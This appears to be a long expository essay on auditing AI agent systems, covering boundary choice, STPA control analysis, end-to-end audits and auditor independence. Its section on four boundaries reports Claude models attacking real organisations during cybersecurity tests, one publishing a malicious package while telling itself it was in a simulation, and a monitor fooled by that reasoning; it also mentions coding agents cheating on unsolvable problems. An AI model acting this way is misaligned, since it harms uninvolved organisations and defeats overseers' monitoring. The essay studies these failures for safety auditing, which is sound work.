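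SureshKumar and Kannan's theorems provide part of an answer. When a set of interactions is enough to determine an outcome, the analyst can remove unnecessary members until every remaining one is needed. One outcome can have several of these minimal sets. The analyst can safely ignore an interaction if it belongs to no minimal set for any outcome of interest in any situation under consideration.

In the warehouse, each order for 600 pallets forms a minimal set by itself, so both stay in the audit. The auditor can leave out the late duplicate, unless Firm A also wants to avoid paying twice for the same order. SureshKumar and Kannan prove more generally that adding an outcome can make an adequate description inadequate.

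What belongs in the audit also depends on which situations the auditor considers. On the day of the overflow, the approver did nothing and so had no interaction with the orders. An auditor who considers only that day could drop the approver from the audit. The approver's importance becomes clear only when the auditor also considers days when the approver places a hold.

The theorems don't identify which interactions determine an outcome. The analyst has to declare that, using knowledge of the business. They also say nothing about whether anyone could change an interaction or whose outcomes should count. Adding Churchman's questions, Ulrich's concern for people who are not involved, and Zhu and Cai's treatment of affected outsiders suggests three tests for stopping:

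- Would changing this element, alone or together with others, alter an outcome that matters?
- Can anyone act there?
- Who is affected?

These tests are an inference from the four works, not an established procedure. If changing an element would alter an outcome and someone could make the change, the auditor examines the element. If the change would matter but nobody can make it, the auditor records an assumption and tests how the system copes when the assumption fails. If no change to the element would matter, the auditor leaves it out. Asking who is affected can add outcomes, and the auditor must then repeat the other two tests for each one.

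For the original overflow, with two orders of 600 pallets, the results might be:

| Element | Would a change alter the outcome? | Can anyone act there? | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "available" | Yes, a clearer one could prevent both orders | Whoever maintains the stock record | Examines it |
| The restocking agent | Yes, if the purchasing agent also changes | Firm A | Examines it |
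| The approver's workload | Probably | Firm A's managers | Examines it |
| Customer demand | Possibly | Nobody, at least not directly | States an assumption and tests high and low demand |
| The model's training | Uncertain, since another model might misread the label too | The model's provider | Tests the model in Firm A's system and reads the provider's documents |
| Firm B's payroll software | No | Firm B | Leaves it out |

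An auditor who asks who is affected will also have to consider the drivers. If it matters that no driver waits more than an hour, the auditor has to examine the delivery schedule. The schedule did not affect whether the warehouse overflowed, because the pallets would not have fitted at any hour.

The tests are too broad if applied literally. An auditor would have to examine Firm A's power supply, because someone could have prevented the orders by cutting it off. The auditor should consider only changes that would prevent the harm while leaving the useful work intact, and deciding which changes do so again requires judgement.

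An auditor may also not know whether an element matters until after examining it. A quick trial, such as rerunning the agents with the field relabelled "free spaces", can show whether the label deserves more attention. An element that the auditor safely left out may also start to matter later, when Firm A adds an agent or changes who approves orders.

### Four boundaries around the same incidents

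A series of incidents in 2026 shows how the explanation of an event changes with the boundary of the audit. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was working alone to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

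Four successive boundaries, each including everything inside the one before, give different accounts:

| Boundary | What an audit could find | What it would still assume |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Some models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and some attacked anyway | The instructions were accurate and complete |
| Instructions and tools | The prompts set no limits on where to search, and the usual safeguards were off | The network was sealed |
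| The test network | The network had an open internet connection | Someone was responsible for checking it |
| The organisations involved | Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed the open connection | The companies' accounts are complete |

The clearest evidence of a fault in a model comes from Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public registry while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran the model from points partway through the incident with different evidence. Clearer signs that the targets were real changed the model's actions little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identifies two problems across the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

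Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions. The models were also right this time when they concluded that the exercise was simulated.

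Anthropic had audited its models before release but had not discovered how serious these problems were. It had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. So even an auditor interested only in the model has to vary the environment it is tested in.

Including the instructions in the audited system helps explain the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran the scenario with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might have prevented this incident, though the reruns give less reason to think it would have stopped Mythos 5.

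Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) asks testing partners to phrase limits on a model's access as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim becomes false and may mislead the model.

How well the monitors around a model work can also depend on the model. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor designed to find dangerous behaviour after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An auditor who tested the monitor only on honest reasoning would have overestimated how well it worked.

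The test network was the most direct cause. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and in August it admitted that it had relied largely on this one defence. The network also made the task harder to complete honestly. In two incidents, the models had trouble reaching their intended fictional targets before they turned to real ones. Vaid's coding agents likewise cheated on problems that no program could pass legitimately. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm before testing that the network is sealed and the exercise has a solution.

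Sealing the network would have prevented the harm without correcting the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The network misconfiguration can't explain those runs, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given the model internet access.

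The widest boundary includes the organisations, which helps explain why the connection stayed open. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Either company could have checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the tests as they ran. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, but it has arranged an independent investigation, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was conducting its own.

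An earlier choice of boundary may have contributed to the incidents. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It also said that its internal security was not a contributing factor, because the incidents happened in a partner's environment. That is reasonable if the boundary contains only Anthropic's own systems. But Anthropic uses such tests to decide how to release its models safely. If outside tests are part of that process, they should still count as part of it when they go wrong. Anthropic seemed to accept this in July, when it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

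The organisations also influenced the model. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises meant to teach it to respect limits and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and the two scored similarly on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An audit that began with the organisations could therefore lead back to the model.

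In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after learning more, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said, and that misaligned behaviour was a second failure alongside the misconfiguration. An audit with a wider boundary should therefore still examine the model.

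An auditor should not treat the defences of the organisations whose systems the models entered as a safeguard, even though those defences meet the stopping tests. Better defences might have kept the models out, and the organisations could have installed them. But the organisations had never agreed to take part, and counting their defences would make them responsible for containing a test they knew nothing about. They belong in the audit as affected parties, and the auditor should ask how soon they learned what had happened. The earliest of the three incidents in the July report dated from April, and Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

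Anthropic also had to decide which records to search. Its July review covered about 141,000 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The review missed another set of connected runs, where Anthropic found the fourth incident, dating from January, in August. It then searched about 481 million records, using a quick scan for signs of internet access to select 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other cases as serious. The July review had relied on Anthropic knowing which environments were connected, even though a mistake about this had caused the incidents. The wider search relied less on that knowledge, but it used Claude to review the records the scan selected.

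## Mapping the people and organisations that control an agent

After deciding what belongs in an audit, an auditor has to find out which people and organisations control what, and what each of them knows when they act. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation already do this using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part of the system broke.

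The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. Nobody could drive the disabled cars ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, but nobody was controlling how they affected each other.

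Older methods divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if components behave the same way alone as they do together and no feedback loops connect them. Anyone who tests Firm A's restocking agent without its purchasing agent relies on the same assumptions.

### Step one: losses, hazards and a boundary

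The analyst starts by asking stakeholders which losses they want to prevent. At Firm A these might include injuries, damaged goods, wasted money and the hours that lorry drivers spend queuing. Choosing whose losses to include is a value judgement, which boundary critique can help to expose.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Firm A's main hazard could be "more pallets on order than free spaces". This causes an overflow in the worst case, when sales stall and every lorry arrives on the same morning, but the firm may avoid one by selling enough stock before the delivery.

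Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a part or a cause at this stage. An analyst who wrote "an agent misreads the stock record" as the hazard might never consider the other ways to order too much. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that pallets on order must not exceed free spaces. If that constraint is violated, a second one requires Firm A to notice the excess and cancel or divert pallets before they arrive.

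The boundary goes around whatever the system's designers have some control over. At a nuclear plant, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind. At Firm A, it includes the agents, the stock record, the approval rule and the approver's workload, but not customer demand. The model provider and Firm B are harder to place because Firm A can't direct either of them, but it can choose a different model and negotiate a contract. A sensible compromise is to include Firm A's dealings with both companies and leave the way they run their own businesses outside the boundary.

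### Step two: who controls whom

The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions to reach a goal. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls. In the buying agents' process model, the warehouse held 400 pallets, but it actually held 600.

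With some details added to the example, Firm A's control structure looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it receives | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | The approver, by setting the workload and the two-hour rule | Complaints about delayed orders | How many orders nobody checked |
| Approver | The buying agents, by holding orders | A request giving the quantity | How many spaces are free, and the total on order |
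| Purchasing and restocking agents | The stock, by ordering | The stock record and Firm B's acceptances | What the other agent has ordered |
| Model provider | The model in both agents, by updating it | General reports of errors | How the model reads Firm A's stock record |
| Contract manager | Firm B's deliveries, through the terms of the contract | Invoices and delivery dates | Whether Firm B would question an unusually large order |

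Drawing the structure alone can expose a flaw. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, and several controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same process. Firm A has both problems. The manager sets the approver's workload without finding out how many orders go unread, and two agents fill one warehouse without seeing each other's orders.

On the diagram, the line from the approver to the agents means only that the approver has a way to hold an order. Like any other line, it doesn't show that the agents obey. The later steps cover whether the approver uses this control and whether the hold takes effect.

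### Step three: actions that would be unsafe

For every control action, the analyst asks how it could create a hazard in four ways: by its absence, by its presence, by its timing, or by lasting too long or stopping too soon. A wrong amount counts as a form of unsafe presence. Some of the answers for Firm A are:

| Control action | Missing | Present but unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
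|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buying agent's order | Stock runs out, which is a different hazard | It orders 600 pallets when 400 spaces are free | It orders before the other agent's order appears in the record | Not applicable to a single act |
| The approver's hold | Nobody holds an order that won't fit | The approver holds the smaller order and lets the larger one through | The hold comes after the two hours | The approver lifts it before anyone has checked the space |
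| The manager's limit on workload | There is no limit | The limit is higher than one person can check | The manager lowers it only after a surge in orders | A temporary increase becomes permanent |
| The provider's model update | A known fault remains | The update changes how the model reads records | It arrives in the busiest week | The provider withdraws the old version before Firm A has tested the new one |
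| The right to cancel in Firm B's contract | The contract has none | It covers only damaged goods | The firms agree on it after the order | It expires before a clerk can check the space |

Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because an order for 600 pallets is harmless if the warehouse is empty. This requirement also lets the method capture emergent effects. If each agent orders 300 pallets, the unsafe action is "orders 300 when another 300 are already on the way", which an analyst can't write down without considering the other agent.

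The analyst lists an unsafe action even when a safeguard might catch it. Firm A must include the agents' orders even though an approver exists, since in the worst case the approver does nothing.

### Step four: scenarios that explain them

Finally, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, received an unsafe instruction or held a false belief. The analyst also looks for correct actions that do not have their intended effect.

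Both agents based their orders on a false belief because they misread accurate feedback. A clearer label could correct this.

The approver's missing hold can be traced back to the manager. If 60 large orders arrive in an hour and the approver has time to check only 20, the other 40 go ahead unread. Because silence counts as consent, the log marks them "approved", and the manager believes the approver is keeping up. An investigator who stopped at the approver would make the approver a moral crumple zone. In this scenario, the manager is responsible for capping the number of orders and monitoring how many go unread.

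A hold can also fail after the approver places it. If the approver had held the purchasing agent's original order, the ordering system might have treated the automatic duplicate as a new order and let it through. A worst-case analysis has to include this possibility.

The scenarios for the outside companies start from what each company doesn't know. The provider has never seen Firm A's stock record, so it might release an update that makes the model misread a field it used to read correctly. Firm A therefore needs someone responsible for repeating its own test after every update. Firm B's sales agent accepts both orders because it has no information about the warehouse. The contract manager could negotiate a maximum order size and a right to cancel until the lorries leave, neither of which requires Firm B to reveal how its agent works.

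### Revising the method for AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and found that the first step needed the most revision. One warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, another sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third turns text into images that artists use for storyboards.

STPA analysts have mostly focused on death, injury and damage. Rismani and colleagues added poor performance and a wide range of social harms, such as a loss of patients' privacy or of artists' creativity. This departs more from usual practice than from the definition of a loss, because Leveson and Thomas had already included any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. Their examples include leaks of sensitive information.

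Rismani and colleagues made a more substantial change to the boundary. They drew three boundaries per system, around the processes of developing and using it, and made a control diagram for each. They chose these processes rather than the model because developers reported that they had little insight into what a model had learned, or control over it, but did control which data to collect and how to train and test the model. This follows the original rule of including what people can control. For the image generator, "use of the platform" was too vague a boundary, so they narrowed it to producing and sharing a particular storyboard, where the artist can still decide what to publish.

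They also found that a system's place in the control structure can change even when the system itself does not. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. The same could happen at Firm A if managers criticised the approver for every hold that delayed a delivery. The diagram would still show the approver above the agents, but in practice the agents would decide.

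*RL-STPA* (2026) likewise reinterprets the steps for controllers that learn their decision rules through training. Nobody at Firm A can read its agents' rule for interpreting "available", whereas an engineer can read the rule for when an aircraft's brakes engage.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 paper by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, analysed coding agents inside a generic AI developer and drew the system boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation. A similar boundary around Firm A would exclude the provider and Firm B. An analyst could still record the assumption that Firm B accepts every order, but might not think of asking Firm B to reject orders above a certain size. The analysis would also leave out the drivers, unless someone counted their waiting time as one of Firm A's own losses.

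### What a public register left out

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026), a Dutch study, tried STPA on a real public service and involved people from outside the organisation that runs it. The study examined Avola, a rule engine (a program that applies written legal rules) that helps a city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Caseworkers see Avola's recommendation and make the final decision.

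The city, which the study doesn't name, describes Avola in a public register of the algorithms it uses. De Troya and colleagues wanted to know how much of the system an outsider could reconstruct from that entry, and what hazards people with different kinds of knowledge would reveal by helping to map it.

Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman (who mediates between residents and the city), and two for civil society organisations concerned with digital rights and open government. The researchers interviewed the four city employees. They also ran two three-hour workshops, one for two of those employees and one for the four participants from outside the city's staff, in which people drew on the maps.

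Each workshop began with a 20-minute introduction to STPA. Participants then received a large printed map, which the researchers had drafted mainly from the register, and a worksheet with 11 questions, such as what was missing and where they would place themselves. They worked alone for 40 minutes, then compared notes and kept drawing for another 40. The researchers merged the six maps and did the rest of the analysis themselves.

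People added different things depending on their jobs. City staff added the politicians who commission Avola and approve it on the basis of risk assessments. The civil society staff added ways to complain outside the city, including the courts and the data protection authority. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments and whether these still applied to the version in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that could help an applicant.

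Together with interviews and an internal assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, these maps pointed to hazards that readers of the register couldn't have identified:

| What the register states | What the study added | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker makes the final decision | Caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to justify any disagreement with Avola | A caseworker accepts a recommendation based on outdated records, and an eligible person loses benefits |
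| Residents can complain | Complaints go to the caseworker in charge of the case, and the city doesn't track error rates | Nobody notices a pattern of errors, so the developer never corrects it |
| The city has assessed the risks | The assessment mentions "legal tests" but doesn't describe them | An ombudsman can't answer a resident's complaint, and campaigners lack the evidence for a court case |

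The internal assessment included a question about how the city measured Avola's errors. The answer was that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. In the register, the public could see only that an assessment existed.

These are possible failures. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they didn't measure how often it gives bad advice. They also had documents that the public can't easily obtain, and no second team analysed the same documents without the workshops. The study therefore shows that the register was not enough for a safety analysis, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the workshop participants rather than the documents.

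Because Avola is a rule engine, the study supports the mapping method but provides no evidence about how agents behave. Avola can't choose a new tool or start dealing with another company's software. A map of Firm A's agents would have to allow for agents doing either.

### Who is in the room

The ombudsman's staff doubted that a map was the right tool for their work. One said the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. The other said ombudsmen care more about how a person is affected than about how the system works. De Troya and colleagues accept that system maps can't convey the human story. No benefit applicants, caseworkers or Avola developers took part, so the account of how caseworkers come to trust Avola is partly conjecture.

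The same dependence affects expert analysts. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS, a related method, by comparing participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, compare their lists. At Firm A, pooling the work of three software engineers would probably help less than adding a warehouse clerk, who knows how often the stock record is wrong.

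Even the right people could produce an incomplete analysis. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories of unsafe action as provably complete, but the proof covers only the columns of the table, and analysts supply the rows. If nobody mentions the restocking agent, the analysts can fill in every column for the purchasing agent without finding a conflict between the two.

The fourth step is also open-ended, since an analyst can always imagine another cause. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make omissions easier to find when the control structure is correct, but it helps less when the structure leaves out a controller.

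### Maps that go out of date

A map of who controls a system can become outdated while everyone still relies on it. Leveson and Thomas describe the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The safety of the airspace depended on two air traffic controllers being on duty, pilots obeying their onboard collision-avoidance system if it contradicted the controllers, and airlines training pilots to do so. But the control centre had stopped keeping two controllers on duty at night, and the airline had not given the training for a long time. Apparently, either nobody was responsible for checking that these conditions still held, or whoever was responsible did not check.

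Those arrangements decayed over months or years. An agent with access to the open web could make Firm A's map obsolete in an afternoon by finding a new supplier or handing part of its task to another agent. A model update could also make the map obsolete without adding a line to it. Rismani and colleagues found that changes in what a system can do, or in how people use it, were a recurring source of hazards that conventional STPA doesn't usually consider.

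Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down the assumptions behind each control and choosing a warning sign for each assumption, which they call a leading indicator. Firm A might write "only two agents place orders" and "no more than 20 large orders an hour reach the approver". A simple program could check both against the order log and alert a named manager if either stopped being true. Firm A could also prevent its agents from adding suppliers or tools without permission, which would keep the map accurate for longer but reduce flexibility. Neither measure helps with assumptions that people made without noticing.

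Tools built on language models could make it less work to redo the whole analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in the tool itself. For example, someone could tamper with the description of the system to steer the results, or the tool could email a report before anyone had resolved its errors. If Firm A used such a tool to redraw its map every night, the map would also have to include the tool and the person who checks it.

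### Whether the method prevents accidents

Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that nobody had told the analysts about. The results are encouraging, but they come from the people who developed the method, and finding more causes does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

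The nearest evidence from software comes from Google. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, reports that a Google team used STPA during design to prevent major incidents, and that in one case it saved months of rework. This is the company's own account, and it concerns software outages. Work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to derive limits on how agents use tools, but presents this as a vision. None of the systems that Rismani and colleagues analysed was an agent of this kind.

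There is therefore little evidence so far that STPA reduces accidents with agents. Firm A could run a small test by asking analysts who haven't heard about the overflow to apply STPA to the original set-up. If they list the misread label, the second order and the approver's unread queue, the method has at least found the causes of one known failure. Testing whether it prevents failures would take longer, because Firm A would have to make the changes and compare its later incidents with those of similar warehouses that hadn't used the method.

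## What end-to-end audits find and what limits them

An end-to-end audit follows real cases through a process, from the first decision to the outcome, and measures what happened, whereas STPA helps an analyst list possible failures. Such audits are still uncommon, and most of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed a method instead of applying one.

### Five years of job applications in Barcelona

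Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, helps employers find candidates. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records of this process from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy.

The process has seven stages, and information was missing at every one:

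| Stage | Who decides | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A documented check for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Agency | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | The keywords |
| 4. TalentClue searches its profiles | Platform and analyst | How the platform ranks people, and which filters the analyst used |
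| 5. TalentClue returns some profiles | Platform | Who was left out |
| 6. The analyst picks a shortlist | Analyst | The reasons |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on the results |

TalentClue's filters include sex and age, and nobody can tell how often analysts used them.

Galdón-Clavell first compared the candidates with Barcelona's workforce to see who was absent from the start. For later steps, the main measure was the disparate impact ratio:

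ratio = share of one group that advances / share of the reference group that advances

US regulators use 0.80 as a rough threshold for concern, but Spanish and EU law set no threshold. Galdón-Clavell calculated the ratio for whole groups, then within salary bands, contract types and age groups.

Overall, the process looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply a ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists looked different:

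| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Among candidates aged 46–55, the ratio was 0.77. Women's profiles also went to vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the data. The agency may never have reached them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset.

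Galdón-Clavell says a model-only audit would miss the contrast between 0.93 and these results, which seems only partly right. The overall hiring figures already include decisions by analysts and employers, so they are not a test of TalentClue, whose matching method the company did not disclose. Much of the contrast comes from breaking down one average by salary and contract, which an auditor could also do in a narrower audit.

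The benefit of following the whole process is clearer in the real estate and architecture sector. Women were 27.0% of candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. The drop came after the matching, so a test of the platform's matches would have missed it. The drop doesn't prove that analysts discriminated, because the records don't include candidates' qualifications or experience. One person can also appear in many records, so the statistical tests may overstate how certain the results are.

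An audit's findings can also depend on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of all candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving the men's and women's rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position improved too, but the data can't show why. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits.

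The audit involved no language-model agents, so it supports the method but provides no evidence about how agents behave. If an agent replaced the analysts, the agency could log every keyword and filter, which would fill the gap at the third stage. But one agent would apply the same tendencies to every vacancy, whereas tendencies presumably vary among analysts.

### Testing a person and an AI as a team

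Suppose Firm A's agents get five orders in 100 wrong and, in a test with few orders, the approver catches 80% of the wrong ones. Combining the two results suggests that one wrong order in 100 gets through. But if 60 orders arrive in an hour and the approver has time to read only 20, the approver catches about 27% of the wrong ones, and 3.7 in 100 get through. Separate tests of the agents and the approver would miss this higher error rate.

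When a person acts on a model's output, the result mixes the model's behaviour with the person's intentions, and an auditor can't easily separate them. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) therefore argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditors should measure the risk from the joint behaviour of people and AI, though they acknowledge that good benchmarks for teams of people and AI don't exist. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, so the test should include the rule that decides which outputs reach a reviewer.

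Most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The field experiment in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) is more informative and resembles Firm A's situation. An AI system decided how much stock to put in a Chinese retailer's vending machines. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no changes to the AI's decisions, unlimited changes, or at most two reductions per machine.

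Workers who could make unlimited changes cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Workers limited to two reductions cut stock by 1.28% without harming sales, because they chose the products more carefully. More human control therefore had drawbacks as well as benefits. An approver at Firm A who held every order would prevent every overflow but leave the warehouse empty, so an audit should count orders held by mistake as well as orders that should have been held but weren't.

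Testing only the model can also make a system look worse than it is. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared selection rates for women and men in the database of Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped them and 0.85 for recruiters who looked at them before searching further. The AI alone would fail the 0.80 threshold, but recruiters using its recommendations would pass. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, though, so some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of job involved.

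People and AI working together don't reliably outperform the better of the two alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which the combination did worse on average. The room for improvement can be small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and the human right on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. But in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court documents with an AI assistant generally did better than either unaided people or the assistant alone.

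What the person knows may explain some of the variation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. Firm A's approver sees only the quantity ordered. Showing the approver the number of free spaces would probably help more than showing a second AI's opinion.

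Asking approvers whether a new display helps is not enough to test it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### How independent is the auditor?

Firm A might use another agent to check its buying agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, published a protocol in September for grading how independent such a check is. It gives three separate grades from 0 to 3:

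| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What the auditor shares with the audited system (S) | Who could alter the evidence undetected (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | Model family, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team under the same managers | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, but not the agent |
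| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | Only a provider that fabricates records before sealing them |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Nobody, unless they break the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

grade = min(P, S, E)

A regulator-appointed auditor still scores 0 if it uses the audited model and relies on the agent's own account. If a provider won't disclose which model it uses, S can't exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the final opinion.

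Suppose Firm A's internal audit team runs a checking agent on the same model as the buying agents and gives it the provider's logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. The checker misreads "available: 400" the same way the buying agents did, so even if the audit team is diligent, the checker approves the order for 600 instead of catching the error.

Using a different company's model with different tools would raise S to 2, but that model might still misread the ambiguous label. A simple program that compares the 600 pallets ordered with the 400 free spaces would reject the order if its programmer knew what "available" meant. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the programmer and whoever set up the agent can share a misunderstanding, which no list of shared components would reveal.

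Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the cost of sharing a model with a calculation about a similar procurement agent. Suppose each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses come from weaknesses that every copy of the model shares. A second copy then catches only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. If the internal team reports 60% of what the checker finds, the audit reports

0.099 × 0.60 = 5.9%

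of the missed faults. It reports none of the faults that an operator can erase from the logs. Adding more copies barely helps, because even an unlimited number would catch only 10% of what the first one missed.

The 90% and 60% are assumptions, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The limit on extra copies also depends on some faults defeating every copy. If faults only varied in difficulty, more checkers would keep helping.

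The overall grade can also be misleading. In the same model, an internal team with independent tools and secure evidence (grades 1, 3 and 3) reports at least 51.6% of each type of fault considered. An outside firm with grades 2, 2 and 2 has a higher overall grade but reports as little as 45.8% of some types. An audit report should therefore give all three grades.

Independence also doesn't guarantee that the evidence is complete. Firm A's order log could be tamper-proof and still lack the purchasing agent's order if the firm started recording an hour late. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to state what each important record covers and what it leaves out. Their calculation ignores false alarms, so a checker that flagged every order would look perfect.

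Evidence from peer review supports using different models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would probably also increase when systems' findings are combined.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI checks of clinical notes, and neither extra votes nor new prompts solved it. The approver's missing hold at Firm A was also an omission, so a program that lists every large order without a recorded decision would be a better check than asking an AI whether anything looks wrong.

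### Access, confidentiality and cost

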